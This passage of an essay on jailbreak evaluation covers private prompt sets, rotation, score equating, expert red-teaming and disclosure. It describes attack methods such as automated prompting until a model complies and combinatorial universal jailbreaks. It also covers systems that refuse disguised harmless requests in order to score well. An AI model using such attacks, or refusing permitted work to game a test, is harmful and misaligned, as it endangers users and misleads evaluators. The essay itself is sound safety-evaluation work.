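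| Most successful for each request | 73.3% | 38 | 100% |
| A mixture of the last two | 80.3% | 34 | 100% |

The most powerful set was the worst at distinguishing between models, probably because it jailbroke nearly all of them. An evaluator that wants to compare systems would do better to choose the most successful prompts for each request. Zhang and colleagues report that their sets remained effective across 13 held-out models, including proprietary, specialised and newer ones.

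An evaluator could build a set this way entirely on its own computers, so no developer would see a prompt before the first test. It could then make another edition by rerunning the process with different random choices, new attack methods or new development models.

The same results also show how easily a new edition could differ in difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues changed the selection rule but kept the same pool, the average success rate moved by almost 29 points. An evaluator therefore has to include the selection rule and the development models in its specification. Using newer models or attacks keeps the test up to date but changes the scale.

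New prompts may also be less new than they look, because every edition would disguise the same 200 seed requests. A private evaluator would need to replace the seeds as well, and shouldn't take the new ones from a public benchmark.

### Drawing from millions of combinations

Evaluators can also renew a test by combining attack components in new ways. FAR.AI's leaderboard has 67 components, which can form more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted the components from public sources, since they expect exact copies of well-known prompts to work less well.

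Running every combination on every request would cost too much, so Timm and colleagues filter the combinations in stages. They first try each one on eight harmful requests in each of the five areas. If it works on at least half the requests in an area, they try it on 24 different ones from that area. If it works on half of those too, they run it on all 72 to see whether it reaches the 75% needed to count as universal.

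That threshold is effectively stricter than 75%, because the automated judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If it missed that share for every combination, an attack would have to work on about 98% of the requests to reach a measured 75%. The judge may miss fewer when an attack works very well, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks.

Random draws make rotation fairly simple. FAR.AI could draw another 1,000 combinations by the same rules, and the new set would differ from the old one in difficulty only by chance. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the first 1,000 combinations were universal, and the universal share in two such draws would usually differ by no more than about two percentage points. Random attacks also seem to find the same weaknesses as an expert's attacks. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of the two weaker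 models with the five areas.

FAR.AI has less fresh material than the number of combinations suggests, though. Every attack contains one of 23 core components, which the draw uses about equally often. A developer that learned to block one component would stop about 4% of the attacks in any future draw, even if FAR.AI had never used those combinations before. A new draw would also need new harmful requests, or developers could prepare for the existing 360.

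Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks in a space of 100 million combinations. FAR.AI allows for this in its cost estimates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its launch announcement, says only that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, compared with $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyberattacks alone.

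FAR.AI publishes its results by model and area, its sampling and scoring methods, the judge's error rates and shortened examples of harmful replies. It redacts operational details of the attacks that worked. According to the launch announcement, FAR.AI also held some attacks back. Those could serve as a reserve for later editions, as long as they stay out of the version developers receive.

FAR.AI also used the same kinds of attack to compare successive versions of one model. Expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they produced a similar number or more on the newer model. Because the test stayed nearly the same, most of that change must have come from the model.

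### From 19.8 points to 7.57

MLCommons's two jailbreak releases show how hard it is to measure changes in model safety when the test changes too. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, October 2025) reported that attacks raised the average violation rate by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5. In version 1.0 the rise was 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller rise is not direct evidence of safer models, because so much else had changed between versions.

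| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested systems | 39 unnamed open models, chosen to test as many as possible | 8 named open models, chosen by downloads, size and vendor |
| Seed prompts | 1,200 from a public demonstration set | 264, screened on twelve systems and then chosen by people |
| Hazards | 12 | 11, without specialised advice |
| Attacks | At least 19 | 12, with results for 11 |
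| Written standard | AILuminate 1.0 | AILuminate 1.4 |
| Judge | One model with written instructions | Several models working in stages |
| Violations the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses it wrongly flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Reference system for grades | A small, capable open model | The smaller system with the second-best baseline |
| Violation rate, plain requests | 20.1% | 11.08% |
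| Violation rate, under attack | 39.9% | 18.65% |

The choice of systems probably explains much of the difference. The gap in version 1.0 came almost entirely from its three smaller models, whose average of about 21 points is close to the earlier result. MLCommons had aimed for five smaller and five larger models, but two of the ten dropped out when a cloud company changed which models it offered. If the panel had included five smaller models with the same average, the overall gap would have been about 10 points, nearly three points larger than it was.

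Removing specialised advice explains almost nothing, since that category's violation rate rose by 20.3 points in version 0.5, close to the average rise. The choice of attacks could explain a great deal, because Goel and colleagues found that a few tactics caused most of the violations and that including weak ones lowered the average.

The size of the apparent improvement also depends on the scale. The gap fell by 62% when measured in percentage points, but by only 37% in log-odds. Attacks multiplied the odds of a violation (the violation rate divided by the rate of safe responses) by about 2.6 in version 0.5 and about 1.8 in version 1.0.

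Developers may have had some warning too. Goel and colleagues said they were privately describing the attacks to the owners of the systems they tested. If version 1.0 reused any of those attacks, some developers could have prepared for them. MLCommons keeps both lists secret, so outsiders can't check for reuse.

MLCommons could have made the releases much easier to compare with a few extra runs. Scoring stored responses from version 0.5 with the new judge would have isolated the judge's effect without sending out any prompts. MLCommons could also have run several of the original 39 systems on the new test. Outsiders can't look for systems that appear in both releases, because the public results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, lists the systems only by number.

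### Converting scores between sets

School examiners have long had to compare scores from different tests. SAT candidates sit different versions in different months, and the College Board adjusts for differences in difficulty, a process called equating, so that a score means much the same on any version. One common method is to repeat some questions in two versions, as anchor prompts are repeated in a jailbreak test. If this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the repeated questions but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder than the ones they replaced.

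*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends the same approach for AI. Its example is Hugging Face's leaderboard, where scores from the two versions could no longer be compared directly after the tests got harder. One benchmark is partly comparable across both versions and might be used to link their scores.

AI evaluators can also keep a reference system, such as a model with public weights, and run it on both the old and new sets. The model won't have learned anything between runs. School examiners rarely have this option, because a candidate can't sit every version of an exam. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) similarly links the parts of a large benchmark by running the same models on all of them.

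Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reference system violates on 12% of the old set and 18% of the new one. Another system, which never took the old test, violates on 12% of the new set. To estimate its score on the old scale, the evaluator can assume that the new prompts raise every system's log-odds by the same amount:

$$s = \ln\frac{0.18}{0.82} - \ln\frac{0.12}{0.88} \approx 0.476$$

Adding 0.476 to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds by about 1.61. The other system's odds on the new set are 0.12 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.136, so its odds on the old set should be about 0.136 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.085. Converting back to a rate gives

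0.085 ÷ 1.085 ≈ 7.8%.

The assumption comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that MLCommons also plans to use for its prompts. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a violation equal the prompt's strength minus the system's resistance. If every prompt becomes stronger by the same amount, every system's log-odds rise by exactly that amount when the prompts are equally strong, but only approximately when their strengths vary.

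Subtracting the reference system's rise of six percentage points would give 6% instead, but the same subtraction would turn a safer system's 4% on the new set into an impossible −2% on the old one. Using log-odds avoids this problem but can't convert a score of exactly zero, which the safest systems may well achieve.

The converted score is less certain than the original because it also includes the reference system's random errors. With 1,000 independent prompts in each set, the 95% interval around 7.8% runs from about 5.8% to 10.4%. Adding reference systems would narrow the interval somewhat, but their errors wouldn't be fully independent because they would all be tested on the same prompts.

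MLCommons calculates relative grades by dividing each system's violation rate by a reference system's. These grades are roughly comparable between releases only if MLCommons keeps the same reference system and the new prompts change every system's violation rate by about the same proportion.

### When one system is weaker to a new attack

New prompts often don't affect all systems alike. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 new prompts use the same kinds of attack as the old set and are equally hard, and the other 200 use a new kind. The reference system and two others get these invented results:

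| | Familiar attacks (800 prompts) | New attack (200 prompts) | Whole new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system | 12% | 42% | 18% |
| System A | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| System B | 2% | 52% | 12% |

The constant shift converts both A and B to 7.8% on the old scale, but A would have scored 12% on the old set and B 2%. No single conversion can be right for both, because A has a good defence against the new attack but is no better than the reference system at resisting familiar ones, while B has the opposite strengths.

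For nearly every tactic in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, the chart shows at least one system that became safer under attack and another whose rate of safe responses fell by more than 30 points.

Running several systems on both sets can reveal the problem. If the evaluator also ran System A on the old set, it would find no shift, whereas the reference system shifted by 0.476. With 1,000 prompts per set, chance would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. The evaluator would then know not to convert the overall scores.

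*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a finer check that compares individual questions. It puts each language version of a test on the same scale as the English one, using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. It then looks for other questions whose difficulty shifted by more than chance would explain, correcting for the number of questions tested. A jailbreak evaluator could use the same check to compare developers instead of languages. If a prompt suddenly stops working on only one developer's systems, it may have leaked to that developer, or the developer may have fixed that particular weakness.

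The safest solution is for the evaluator to convert results for the kinds of attack that appear in both sets and report the new kind separately. In the example, it would report 12% and 12% for System A and 2% and 52% for System B, which is much more useful to a buyer than 7.8% for both.

### Anchors wear out too

Anchor prompts are more exposed than the rest of the set because the evaluator sends them out in every edition, and a leak among them does more damage. Suppose the new prompts are as hard as the anchors, and a system would normally violate on 12% of either. Its developer has trained on the anchors, so it violates on only 6% of those. An evaluator that used this system's results to compare the two groups would conclude that the new prompts were harder and adjust the system's rate on them from 12% to 6%, even though the system had not improved on the new prompts.

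The evaluator can prevent this by measuring difficulty only on fixed open models whose training ended before it first sent out the anchors. It can also keep a few sealed anchors that it runs only on its own computers or in enclaves. If systems tested in an enclave start to do better on the widely used anchors than on the sealed ones, the widely used anchors have probably leaked.

The evaluator must eventually retire anchors as well, and can replace some in each edition so that every pair of neighbouring editions shares a few. But each link between editions adds error. Suppose that five editions are equally hard and a different reference system connects each neighbouring pair, scoring 12% on 1,000 independent prompts every time. After four links, a score of 12% on the latest edition could correspond to a score from about 7% to 19% on the first, even ignoring the error in the latest score itself.

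Using one open model throughout avoids this accumulation, because the evaluator can compare the first and last editions directly. But an old model gradually becomes a poor stand-in for current systems, especially if it can't follow the newer attacks. A sensible compromise is to run the old and new reference models together for several editions before dropping the old one.

### Publishing retired prompts

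Publishing retired prompts lets outsiders inspect the evaluator's work and check the prompts against any hashes published earlier. However, some of the prompts may still work, and replacements written to the same specification will resemble them, so the retired prompts are good practice material for the next edition. Matching two editions closely makes their scores easier to compare, but it also means that publishing the first reveals more about the second.

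An evaluator can publish a small random sample of retired prompts and hold back the rest, along with all the anchors and any prompt that still works on a widely used system. Before releasing a working attack, it should warn the affected developers. Goel and colleagues recommend the practice of software security researchers, who typically give a company 30, 60 or 90 days to fix a weakness before discussing it publicly. That works for a company that can update its own service, but a waiting period may never make publication safe for an open model, because people who have already downloaded it may keep using the vulnerable version indefinitely.

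## Reading and reporting a private-set score

A low attack success rate on a private set supports the fairly narrow claim that, at the time of the test, this version of the system resisted most prompts like those in the set, as scored by this judge. Secrecy makes it less likely that the developer prepared for the exact prompts, but it doesn't broaden the claim.

### What a perfect score leaves open

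Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator sends 3,000 independent prompts and none of them works. The true success rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the highest rate at which a run of 3,000 failures would still happen 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05<sup>1/3000</sup> ≈ 0.1%

If the true rate were that high, an attacker who sent 5,000 independent prompts would succeed at least once with probability

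1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup> ≈ 99%.

The same perfect score is also compatible with a true success rate of one in a million, at which 5,000 prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of producing a success. So the evaluator can conclude almost nothing from the test about whether a persistent attacker would succeed. To show with 95% confidence that 5,000 tries have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, the evaluator would need about 292,000 independent prompts with no successes.

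Real test sets give a looser upper bound than this. If the 3,000 prompts came from 300 seeds, with ten prompts per seed and a correlation of 0.2 between prompts from the same seed, they would provide as much information as about 1,070 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise to roughly 0.28%. If the judge also missed a fifth of violations, the bound would rise to about 0.35%.

Attackers don't draw prompts at random. If one family of attacks makes up 1% of all the prompts an attacker might try, 10% of the prompts in that family work, and no others do, then the overall success rate is 0.1% and random guessing takes 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who notices that this family gets unusually hesitant refusals, and concentrates on it, needs about ten tries on average.

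Repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, without a jailbreak. When they sent each request once, their strictest judge found no violations. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, the same judge found at least one violation for half of the requests, and they found about 42% in an informal check by hand. Some of the difference may come from judge errors, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers. But a test that sends each prompt once will miss some failures that a user who keeps trying would find.

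The number of tries can also change which attack looks more effective. In another of their experiments, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one based on nested fiction. When the researchers cut the first attack's searches from five to one and gave the second five answers instead of one, the rates changed to 16% and 66%. A single success rate should therefore be reported with the number of attempts, though a curve of success against attempts is better.

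Results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary greatly with the test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in 1,000 random combinations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the same model without its production filters refused only 5.8% of a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts, which attacker models had generated to get past GPT models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. These results don't contradict one another, but a buyer who saw only one of them could get a very wrong impression of the model.

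### Testing by expert attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team that looks for new attacks and adjusts them to each system's behaviour. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026), a New York Times report, describes a session in which a system refused a dangerous request. The team then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it complied. The team also got hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, which took about six hours.

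AISI often has much better access than an ordinary attacker. For one round of biosecurity testing, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and have some protections switched off to test the others separately. A fixed test set makes no use of this access, because every model gets the same prompts whatever the evaluator learns during testing.

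The team usually measures how long it takes to break a system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after GPT-5 came out, the team's leader, Xander Davies, compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break with a public attack the team already knew, and the second took over seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a comparison like this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team had broken every model it had tried to test.

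If a private set contains no attack that works, the evaluator gets a low score but can't tell whether a skilled person could have broken the system within hours. Expert testers can prove that a system is breakable, estimate the effort involved, and show the developer a complete attack that gets past its defences. They can also find attacks that nobody had thought to put in a set. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A set finished in January would almost certainly not have included it.

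Hours of expert effort are hard to compare. Davies says the attackers' methods improve whenever the defences do, so six hours in 2026 may represent a stronger safeguard than seven hours did earlier. The number of hours also depends on who was working, what access they had and which hazard they chose. With a private set, evaluators can report a failure rate with a margin of error, run the same test on 30 systems, and repeat it the next year with anchor prompts. An expert team can't easily do any of these, because it learns as it goes and would approach the thirtieth system differently from the first.

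Both kinds of test need a separate score for each hazard, because an average would hide both strong and weak defences. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes most of the recent progress to developers' work on particular risks, and says that more capable models are only slightly more robust in general.

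OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra had different results for old and new attacks. OpenAI retested Astra and its safeguards on jailbreaks from earlier periods and found no material regressions. Systematic variations on known attacks produced no successful exploits on its cybersecurity benchmark. But searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI says it has added protections against them. One part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and the attackers could read the model's private reasoning. Four outside companies with less access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A failed search by experts is therefore also limited evidence, and readers need to know how long the experts searched and what they could see.

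### Repairing the system uses up the test

AISI says its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Finding weaknesses to repair is a large part of its purpose. The holder of a private set has to weigh each repair against losing a test prompt. It can disclose its successful attacks in three main ways.

| Approach | What the developer gets | Effect on users | Effect on the set |
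|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure at once | Every successful prompt and the reply | Fastest repair | Those prompts and close variants lose their value |
| Disclosure by category | Success rates by hazard and type of attack | Slower repair, though perhaps a more general one | Prompts remain usable |
| Disclosure after a delay | Full prompts when the evaluator retires them | Exposure continues until then | Prompts remain usable until retirement |

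Full disclosure can also distort the next score. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 1,000 prompts succeed. The evaluator gives those 60 to the developer, retires them, and later retests the system on the other 940. None of the 940 succeeded the first time, so if the system answers consistently, it will score zero even if the developer has fixed nothing. If the evaluator adds 60 new prompts, about four would succeed at the original rate of 6%, and the evaluator would still report only 0.4%.

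A random split avoids this. Before testing, the evaluator randomly marks half the seeds for disclosure and seals the rest, which gives each half about 30 successes. It shows the developer only the successes from the open half, then reruns the sealed half after the repair. If the sealed successes fall from 30 to 10, the repair has worked on attacks that the developer never saw. If they stay at 30, the developer has probably just blocked the exact prompts it was shown. The sealed half has to run in an enclave or under a reliable no-retention agreement. Users also stay exposed to any sealed attack that the repair doesn't cover.

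Disclosure by category also has a practical weakness. A developer told only that role-play attacks often work for fraud may be unable to reproduce the problem, or may deny that it is serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers dispute the severity even of findings from Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, which tests many unreleased models and has contacts inside the companies.

Their article is part of a dispute over how outsiders should report jailbreaks. They say only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to do so. For jailbreaks involving weapons, a researcher must be accepted into a bounty programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and submit findings, which the company grades against criteria the researcher can't see. The agreements cover even jailbreaks the company has since fixed. Other developers mostly exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. Barton-Cooper says he reported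 a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and got only an automated reply.

Developers have a reasonable case for some secrecy, because early publication would let criminals use an attack before developers fix the problem. Google objects for a different reason, saying that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. As testers, they would benefit from the change they are campaigning for, but it is hard to justify a permanent ban on discussing fixed problems as a way to prevent misuse.

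One proposal is for agreements to keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. This would suit a private test set well. Anthropic already runs a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5. It has coordinated publication but no non-disclosure agreement, and researchers are free to tell other affected companies.

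In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would tell every affected developer about a jailbreak at the same time, modelled on one that has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. This would be good for users but would suit private test sets less well, because reporting a private prompt would use it up for all of those developers at once. Some sharing may happen even without a clearinghouse, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluator that shows a prompt to one member should probably treat it as exposed to the others.

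The delay in software security also differs from the delay in the table, because the company learns of the weakness at once and only the public waits. An evaluator that delays disclosure to protect its test set withholds the weakness from the company too, which is much harder to justify if the attack is dangerous.

The most dangerous attacks should therefore be exempt from any delay, and the evaluator needs a written severity scale to identify them. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum has released a first framework for grading attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Evaluators could borrow from it, though its authors represent the companies under test and it covers only one kind of harm.

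### Systems that refuse anything suspicious

A developer can get an excellent score on prompts it has never seen by making its system refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak. Role-play, encoded text and elaborate instructions have harmless uses, so a system that rejects them all becomes less useful. It may not be any safer either, because an attacker can make the same harmful request in plain language.

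These invented results show the problem.

| | Plain harmful requests: violations | Disguised harmful requests: violations | Disguised harmless requests: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 1% | 70% |
| System B | 3% | 4% | 5% |

A report that gave only the middle column would lead readers to choose System A, which is the worse system. System A does much better than System B on the attack set, but an attacker who asks plainly will succeed against it 10% of the time, more often than either kind of request succeeds against System B. System A also refuses most people who happen to write in an unusual style.

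Evaluators should write harmless requests in the same form as the attacks. If an attack hides a harmful request in a story, the matching harmless request could use the same kind of story, at about the same length, to ask for a bread recipe. Plain harmless questions aren't enough, because a filter that blocks requests because of the disguise will still let them through. The matching requests also need to stay private, or a developer could train its system to recognise them as exceptions.

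The harmless partners also help to explain low scores on encoded attacks. If a model gives a garbled answer to an encoded request for a recipe, it probably can't read the encoding and resists the harmful version only because it is confused. A more capable successor may be able to read the request and comply. The evaluator should count garbled answers separately from refusals, and should count evasive replies that never answer the question as refusals.

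OpenAI's system card includes figures on this trade-off. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested whether safeguarded versions of two models refused harmful biology requests and allowed benign ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

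Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are and how much damage one could do. Suppose that one biology request in 1,000 is harmful (an invented figure) and that the test's rates apply to ordinary use. Among 100,000 requests, Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful ones than its predecessor and about 3,700 more harmless ones. That might still be worthwhile if one of the 17 could have helped someone cause an epidemic, but not if the only harm prevented were mild insults. Benign requests in a safeguard test are likely to be closer to the boundary than most real questions, so the actual increase in harmless requests refused may be smaller.

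OpenAI reports that, overall, Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones than earlier models. In their biology tests, however, both OpenAI and SecureBio found slightly more unnecessary refusals. OpenAI also warns that some of the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. On the fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Luna resisted 87.5%, compared with 79.8% for the larger GPT-6 Sol. Without results on matched harmless requests, a reader can't tell how much of that lead comes from better judgement.

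### What an adequate report contains

The table gives the contents of an adequate report on a private-set score, with invented entries for an imaginary system.

| Item | Invented entry | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| System version and filters | Version 3.2, tested 4–6 May with the standard customer filters; account monitoring not covered | The score applies only to that configuration |
| Set version and exposure history | Edition 4; the developer had received 10% of the prompts before, under a no-retention contract | Earlier exposure can lower the score |
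| Sample size and clustering | 3,000 prompts from 600 seeds, one attempt each; 1.8% succeeded, with a margin of 0.6 points | Related prompts and single attempts make a result look firmer than it is |
| Judge error | On a labelled sample from this test, the judge missed 12% of violations and wrongly flagged 0.4% of safe replies | Even a few false flags can distort a low rate, as the trouble with MLCommons's error rates suggests |
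| Refusals of harmless requests | 6% in the same disguises, 2% when asked plainly | Blanket refusal can pass for good judgement |
| Number of submissions | Third version scored this year; all three results published | The best of many tries is partly luck |
| Funding | Government grant; the developer paid nothing and had no veto | Readers can judge conflicts of interest |
| Audit | A university team relabelled 400 random replies and checked the run logs | Outsiders can't inspect the prompts themselves |
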